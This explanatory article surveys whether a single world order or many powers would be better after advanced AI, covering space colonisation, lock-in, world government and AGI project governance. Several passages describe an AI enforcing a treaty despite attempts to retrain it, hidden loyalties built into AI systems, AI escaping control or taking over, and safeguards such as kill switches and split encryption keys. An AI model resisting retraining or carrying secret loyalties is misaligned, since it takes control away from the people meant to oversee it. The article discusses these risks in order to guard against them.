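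Their plan starts on Mercury, with one square kilometre of solar panels. Machines use the energy to mine the planet, turn the material into solar collectors, and put them into orbit around the Sun. The new collectors supply more energy for mining, so the work speeds up. At five years per round of processing, the machines would take the whole planet apart in a little over 31 years, and would remove most of the mass in the last four.

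The collectors would then power the launches. Each probe would carry a 30-gram payload and the equipment to slow down on arrival. Faster probes could get farther, because the expansion of the universe is moving distant galaxies out of reach.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Probes sent to each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million | 2 |
| 80% | 762 million | 2 |
| 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 |

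The fastest probes need the most spares because even a tiny grain of dust could destroy one. The most energy-intensive of these launches, at 80% of light speed, would use six hours of the collectors' entire output. If each payload weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the same launch would use 11,400 years of output. Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of their design. If there were ten times as many large dust particles between galaxies, even leaving our small group of galaxies would be difficult.

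All the probes could be launched within decades, but their journeys would take millions or billions of years. The designers would have to decide what goals every colony should have before seeing how the first one turned out.

### Successors that stay loyal

Robin Hanson has argued that colonists who spread in short hops would evolve to expand rapidly and save nothing for later, because the quickest to leave each stop would found the next colony. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this evolution would take many generations of colonies. Probes that fly straight to their targets could settle the reachable universe in two or three generations, which leaves little opportunity for selection.

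The chance that the original goals survive depends heavily on the number of generations of colonies. If each new colony had a 99% chance of keeping its parent's goals, the original goals would survive two generations 98% of the time, but 1,000 generations only about 0.004% of the time.

Direct flights reduce the number of generations but not the number of colonies. If only one probe in a million failed to keep its goals, about 4,000 of the 4.1 billion galaxies would still end up with colonies that had different goals. This would matter more if those colonies could conquer their neighbours. The failures might also share a cause, since every probe would carry any flaw in the original design. Such a flaw might appear only after a colony had spent a million years doing things the designers had never tested.

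Some groups would want to leave because they disagreed with the order at home. If they left at 99% of the speed of light, pursuers at the same speed would never catch them. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group could get there first by putting "police probes" almost everywhere, even in places it had no other use for. A warning sent at the speed of light would overtake the fugitives. A ship at 99% of light speed takes about 101 years to reach a star 100 light years away, so the police there would have about one year's notice. If the ship travelled at half the speed of light, they would have a century. But the police would also be distant successors acting alone, so this solution works only if they stay loyal to the order at home.

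Even with perfect loyalty, a singleton that had settled distant galaxies might not remain one agent. Those galaxies will move permanently out of contact as the universe expands, and the singleton would then become many separate ones.

### Can a plural world lock in too?

The definition of lock-in does not require a single authority. MacAskill describes treaties that AI systems could make permanent. Two countries would agree on the terms and build all their police and military machines to obey the treaty as well as their own governments. They might also jointly build an AI system designed to enforce the treaty despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it.

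Each country would have to verify that the other had no hidden army of disloyal machines. MacAskill thinks this could be possible in principle if researchers learned to read a network's goals from its parameters. Millidge suggests that AI systems might monitor each other's thoughts so closely that deception became very difficult. Without such methods, hidden programs and secret reserves would threaten a treaty, as they threaten agreements between rivals today.

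A permanent treaty could still leave most things free to change. A treaty that only banned attacks would fix the borders and let each side develop as it liked, though one that also forbade new kinds of mind would fix much more.

Powers might also lock in their positions without a treaty. When defending territory takes far fewer resources than attacking it, even a weak power can keep what it has. Past defensive advantages never lasted, because new weapons eventually defeated castles and trenches. MacAskill thinks the advantage could become permanent between star systems if it still held at technological maturity. A defender could use the energy output of an entire star, while an attacker would have to bring everything it needed across light years of empty space.

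In such a world, the first division of the stars could matter more than anything that happened afterwards. Owners could still trade or give away stars, but they would start from that division. If the rule were "finders keepers", whoever was strongest when large-scale settlement began would own most of the universe indefinitely. An auction would favour whoever was richest. *How to make the future better* makes governing space a priority partly for this reason, since almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside our solar system.

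Lock-in could happen even if no army or border enforced it. New generations have often brought new moral views, and MacAskill worries that this would stop if parents and developers designed new minds to share current opinions. A world with thousands of independent states might then keep the same moral blind spots forever, because each state had separately chosen obedient successors.

### Competition without end

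Competition might also never stop changing what minds value. The usual counterargument is that a far-sighted mind can imitate its toughest rivals for as long as it needs to. For example, an AI system that cared only about poetry would first build factories and weapons as efficiently as anyone, then write its poems once it was safe. If every mind could do this, competition would no longer favour some values over others.

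But waiting works only if the mind can ensure that its successors will still care about poetry. Checking a new design takes time, especially if the design is unlike anything before it. A rival that wants its descendants to do well, whatever they value, can skip the checks. If careful minds grew by 9% per generation and careless ones by 10%, the careless minds would grow relative to the careful ones by a factor of 2.5 after 100 generations and more than 9,000 after 1,000.

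A mind that took no care over what it passed on would not win either, because nothing of it would last if its descendants ended up nothing like it. Competition would probably favour some middle degree of faithfulness. Britain, for instance, lost control of its American colonies, but they spread its language much further than it could have from one island.

The most successful degree of caution would depend on how much remained unclaimed. At a frontier, such as an empty star system or a new kind of computer, the first to arrive gain the most, so recklessness is an advantage. Where every resource has an owner, the average family of minds can at most replace itself, and it has less to lose by checking its successors carefully.

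On this path, history would continue much as it has so far, only faster. Nobody could guarantee that any particular value would last, but early choices could still leave traces. Animals have competed fiercely for hundreds of millions of years, yet they still carry features of ancestors from the start of that period.

This competition could end in several ways. A strong enough coalition could ban careless designs. If defence took few resources, careful minds could keep their territory while careless ones grew elsewhere. If civilisations spread in only two generations of long flights, a careless mind's advantage in the example above would come to less than 2%. This last point is weaker than it looks, because the minds in each colony could go through thousands of generations after arriving.

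A world's structure and its capacity to change can therefore combine in four ways:

| | Lock-in | Continued change |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One AI system enforces the same constitution for millions of years | A world republic amends its laws and replaces its leaders |
| Multipolar world | Unbreakable treaties or cheap defence preserve each power's position | Rivals keep redesigning themselves, and competition keeps selecting among their values |

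Different parts of the table could be true at different scales. Light crosses the orbit of Neptune in a little over eight hours, so a single authority could enforce one constitution across the whole solar system. The galaxy might contain millions of such systems, each rigid inside its own borders and too far from the others to rule them. If some of them kept sending out colonies, systems could go on competing with each other long after competition inside them had ended.

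## Would one order be better than many?

If a world order could last for millions of years, people would want to know beforehand whether it was worth having. Bostrom does not think singletons are good in general. He argues for a good one because a world with several independent powers at the top may be unable to solve certain problems, even if each power behaves sensibly.

In an arms race, for example, two rivals that each spend a fifth of their income on weapons end up no stronger relative to each other than if both had spent nothing. Bostrom points out this is costly even when no war follows. He also thinks a singleton set up in advance could share the benefits of a new technology more fairly. Without one, the first state or small group to gain a decisive advantage might keep most of the benefits, and might become a singleton anyway.

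### Burning the cosmic commons

Bostrom's example of a wasteful race through space comes from Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which models colonists who spread from star to star. Hanson assumes that the colonists have varied values, that each colony decides for itself, and that an empty star belongs to whoever arrives first. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier will be the descendants of those who advanced fastest.

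Each colony gathers resources and then launches probes, most of which hit dust or break down on the way. In simplified form, the number of new colonies that one colony founds is

G = R/(C × A).

R is the resources a colony has gathered by the time it launches its probes, C is the resources each probe takes, and A is the number of probes the colony has to launch for one to survive. The winning strategy at the frontier covers the greatest distance per year while keeping G at 1 or more. On average, only one of a colony's probes survives, because if two survived, the colony could have launched a little earlier and its descendants would have pulled ahead.

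Suppose the stars are 10 light years apart, and a new colony starts with enough resources to build one probe and doubles its resources every year. Cautious colonists fly at half the speed of light, and one probe in 10 survives. They need 3.3 years to build 10 probes and 20 years to travel, or 23.3 years per star. Reckless colonists fly at 80% of the speed of light, and one probe in 1,000 survives. They need 10 years to build 1,000 probes and 12.5 years to travel, or 22.5 years per star, so they spread faster even though each new colony takes 100 times as many probes. If the reckless colonists kept half their wealth to enjoy, they would need another year to build, or 23.5 years per star, and would fall behind the cautious ones.

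A singleton could prevent this race by dividing up the stars before anyone left. It would have to act early because, as Hanson told Wei Dai in March 1998, the resources needed to catch a colonist who has a head start grow roughly exponentially with the colonist's lead. Hanson (2008) also argued in *Rapacious hardscrapple frontier* that behaviour at the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial era.

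Colonists may waste less than Hanson's model implies if they fly straight to distant targets, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose. *Space races* adds that competition among the colonists could still change their strategy. Even colonists who waited until after the race to pursue their own aims would have wasted the resources they burned on the way.

### What competition might remove

Bostrom worries that competition could also eliminate things that make life worth living. *The Future of Human Evolution* describes uploaded minds that buy more and more of their mental skills as standard modules, until nobody conscious remains. In another scenario, the minds stay conscious but give up play, humour and friendship, because minds that only work make more copies of themselves. A singleton could change what competition rewards. If workaholic minds multiplied 2% a year faster than playful ones, a tax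 on copying could cancel the difference.

Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* describes many traps of this kind. In one, 1,000 fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If everyone uses a filter, each farm earns $700. A farmer who switches his off earns $999, but if everyone does the same, they all earn nothing. Alexander hoped that a superintelligence with human values could escape such competition and end it.

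Most traps don't require a singleton. For example, a local authority can enforce the use of filters on a lake. The argument for a singleton applies to traps between the world's most powerful agents, because no authority is above them. Even there, a treaty might be enough if its members could verify that everyone complied.

### A vulnerable world

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if people could have made them from household materials. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, such a disaster will almost certainly happen at some point unless civilisation becomes much better at policing individuals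 and governing the world.

Suppose anyone could make a virus that would kill billions, and one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would use it. A police force that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight, and a single country that refused to police its citizens could make everyone else's efforts useless.

Bostrom concludes that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against many such dangers. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* criticises this as a one-size-fits-all remedy. A commenter replied that Bostrom also discusses the dangers of surveillance and says that the strength of the case for it depends on how probable the hypothesis is. Better defences, such as vaccines that can be developed in days, would make surveillance less necessary.

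### If the only government goes wrong

A singleton that went wrong would have no rivals to correct it, and the whole civilisation would suffer. Bostrom also warns that a singleton might add layers of bureaucracy that waste more than coordination saves, and that trying to create one by force could start the war the singleton was supposed to prevent.

The economist Bryan Caplan is particularly worried about totalitarianism. In excerpts from a book chapter that he posted on the economics site Econlib (2005), he observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed after Mao. To last, such a regime has to produce successors who still believe in it. But to keep up with freer rivals, it has to expose those successors to the outside world, which may change their minds. A world government would have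 no rivals, so it would not need to expose its successors in this way.

In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan put at 5% the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. In the chapter, he put it at 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. These are guesses, as he says, but the 250-fold difference shows how much his estimate depends on the existence of other countries. He warns that uniting against threats to humanity could be the greater threat.

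*Stable totalitarianism* presents the danger as less worrying, because a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, and neither would be easy. AI could make both steps easier than they were when Caplan was writing, but most possible world governments would not be totalitarian.

People could not leave a world government, even a free one. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that they could no longer "vote with their feet" by moving away from bad policies. He also argues that voters already know too little about what national governments do, and would know even less about a world government. He supports globalisation, and thinks the world can solve its problems without a common government.

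Hanson also argued, in a 2018 blog post, that even without a tyrant, a world government could adopt a disastrous policy in a passing mood, much as a person in despair might do something irreversible. If the chance of this were 0.1% a year, the government would have only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 years. In a world of many states, the others could carry on if one state made such a mistake.

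### Law or shared values?

Hanson would rather rely on shared law than on giving machines human values. The Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes his hope that machines would protect people's property with the same laws they used among themselves. That hope also gives people a reason to help today's legal institutions survive into the age of AI.

This plan is attractive because it needs much less agreement. Developers would not have to work out which human values to give a machine, just as someone who retires abroad doesn't have to share her neighbours' religion to live safely among them. The plan works best in a plural world, since a machine with no rivals would not need courts to settle its disputes.

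However, a legal system can protect the strong from each other without protecting the weak. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The federal government still removed most of the Cherokee by force six years later, and American courts went on enforcing contracts between settlers. Hanson's plan works only if taking people's property would also endanger the machines' property.

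Dai's reply that merged machines would not need our law depends on machines finding it easier to merge than to make contracts, and nobody yet knows whether they will. He also objected, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, that a future where people merely survive in retirement would still waste most of what the universe could offer. This objection matters a great deal to someone who wants the universe filled with happy lives, but less to someone who mainly wants people to be safe.

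### Where would people fare better?

A singleton could be very good for the universe, or for machines, and still be bad for people. For people, much depends on whether the singleton is aligned. An aligned singleton could end war and poverty and protect people who have nothing to trade, but no other power would be able to stop a misaligned one from taking everything.

If AI systems needed no human labour, having many of them would not necessarily be kinder to people than having one. People might survive by playing the systems off against each other, as small countries have sometimes done with great powers. But they would need something to offer, such as property, votes that still counted, or AI systems of their own. Otherwise they might be bystanders in wars between AI systems, or gradually lose their influence as institutions stopped needing them.

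Suppose, using invented numbers, that the future is worth 100 to people under an aligned ruler and 0 under a misaligned one. In a plural world, it is worth 60 if people keep their bargaining power and 10 if they lose it.

| Chance that a single ruler is aligned | Average value of one order | Better than many powers if people keep bargaining power (60)? | Better if they lose it (10)? |
|---|---|---|---|
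| 5% | 5 | No | No |
| 30% | 30 | No | Yes |
| 80% | 80 | Yes | Yes |

Someone who is confident about alignment and thinks people will soon have no bargaining power should therefore prefer one order, while someone with the opposite views should prefer many.

"Aligned" here has to mean aligned with people generally, because an AI system might do exactly what its owner wanted, and the owner might be a tyrant. If that happened in half the cases where alignment succeeded, the value in the last row would fall from 80 to 40, and a plural world with bargaining power would be better. Alignment matters in the plural world too, because people who own reliable AI systems can use them to bargain.

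Economic changes could also remove bargaining power before anyone chose between one order and many. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores an unlikely but severe case in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He also thinks AI could bring abundance and more freedom than people have ever had.

### One AI project or several?

Governments may face a smaller version of this choice much sooner, if they have to decide whether to combine their countries' AI companies into one project. Having several projects creates more chances for something to go wrong. If each of five projects had an independent 10% chance of building a system that escaped control, the chance that at least one would do so would be 41%. The real risks would overlap because developers use similar methods, which would lower that figure, but each project might also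 take more risks to beat the others.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds that most of the apparent advantages of merging Western projects into one are uncertain. Western companies would stop racing each other, but regulation could also slow them down, and competition can encourage companies to build safer systems and expose each other's mistakes. Pooling chips might give the United States a larger lead over China and more time to pause, but China might respond by pooling its own. A single project could have better security, but it would also be a more tempting target for spies.

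The clearest effect of combining the projects would be to concentrate power. A single project would have no Western rival with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and no competitor to make it sell its best systems to the public. It would also work more closely with the US government. The note tentatively concludes that combining the projects would be bad overall for this reason, but stresses that anyone very confident it would be good is mistaken.

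Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without planning to. The project's board would decide what the AI obeyed and, if a large enough intelligence explosion followed, what happened to everyone else. A private company is the least likely kind of project to get that far, because its government could take it over first.

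If this is a real possibility, the note argues, it would be better for several democratic governments to run the project than for one company or country. Each government would have a reason to stop the others from becoming authoritarian. The note opposes giving every person in the world an equal vote, partly because a country could then gain control by creating millions of digital citizens. It also argues that going from one ruler to 100 million voters increases the range of moral views far more than going from 100 million to eight billion. Even if that is true of moral diversity, billions of people would still have no vote.

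In *An international project to develop AGI* (Forethought, January 2026), William MacAskill describes a possible version modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and the other eight founding members would have 15% between them. Countries in good standing would share 10%, and other members could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could therefore win ordinary votes alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, which the United States and all the other founders could narrowly reach together, with 67%.

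MacAskill tentatively favours such a project but has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion based on software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. Both would weaken the case for giving one project a monopoly.

### A small group with loyal machines

People who run an AI project could also seize power deliberately. Past coups needed many people to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this need in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with machines loyal to him personally. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that other people trusted. A few people could have sole use of AI systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or cyberattacks.

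Their safeguards address each of these routes. Developers could train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Independent experts could inspect systems for hidden loyalties, particularly before the military used those systems. Companies could also share their most powerful systems with several parts of government, so that no official or executive had sole access. If armies bought from several suppliers, a hidden loyalty in one company's systems would not affect every weapon.

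A commenter on the paper pointed out that people who tried to take over with AI might easily lose control to it, because they would have to trust it and could not let many other people check it. Preventing human coups would therefore also make it harder for a misaligned AI to take over.

Having several projects would make a conspiracy easier to catch, since rivals could examine each other's systems, but it would also give more groups a chance to attempt one. Several projects are therefore safer only if a coup by any one of them would probably fail.

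### A singleton that does very little

A middle option exists between a world government that runs everything and none at all. Bostrom's machine that stays in the background and guarantees security could prevent wars, dangerous weapons and the seizure of empty stars. It could leave everything else to many different societies, and people could still move between them.

Even an authority that forbids very little may have to watch almost everything. To stop someone from making a deadly virus at home, it would need to know what happened in every home where that was possible. AI might help by reporting only real threats and immediately deleting everything else, but people would have to trust that it did.

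It would also be hard to fix the limits of a minimal singleton's powers in advance. If it stopped only violence, competition could still favour joyless minds, which could win without attacking anyone. If it also regulated how minds copied themselves, it would be involved in one of the most important decisions its citizens could make. A minimal singleton is a better answer to weapons and land grabs than to the dangers that Bostrom and Alexander see in evolution.

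Sandberg asks whether people can have the benefits of much better coordination "without losing a liveable niche for humanity". A minimal singleton might make this possible by guaranteeing people some land, energy and legal rights that no machine could buy or take away. The guarantee would protect people even if their labour was worth nothing.

### Dividing power inside one order

A singleton needs one highest authority, but that authority could have several parts that restrain each other. One AI system might propose rules, a second enforce them and a third inspect the other two, while an elected assembly could replace any of them. If all three were copies of the same model, they might share a flaw or cooperate against the assembly, so it would be safer if different developers built them.

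MacAskill's proposal also divides power physically. Half the project's computers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the parameters of its AI models and give each founding member a part.

Mathematicians can split a secret so that only a large enough group can recover it. The simplest method hides a number as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Any two points on the line reveal the number, but one point alone reveals nothing. More complicated curves allow higher thresholds. If any six of the nine founders could recover the key, no five could steal the model, but any four could block its use. This protects the model only while it is stored, because the project has to decrypt it to run it.

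These checks have drawbacks. If each of nine members had a 1% chance per year of pressing a kill switch by mistake or as blackmail, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 9% a year. A system that several members must approve may also be too slow to stop an attack. MacAskill mentions a milder version in which each founder can destroy only its own chips, so one mistake would not shut down everything.

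He would also make the arrangement temporary, with new terms due within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. People should be better at designing a lasting order once AGI can advise them. But the project might by then be strong enough to ignore the deadline, so its members would have to keep their switches and their parts of the key until they had agreed on a replacement.
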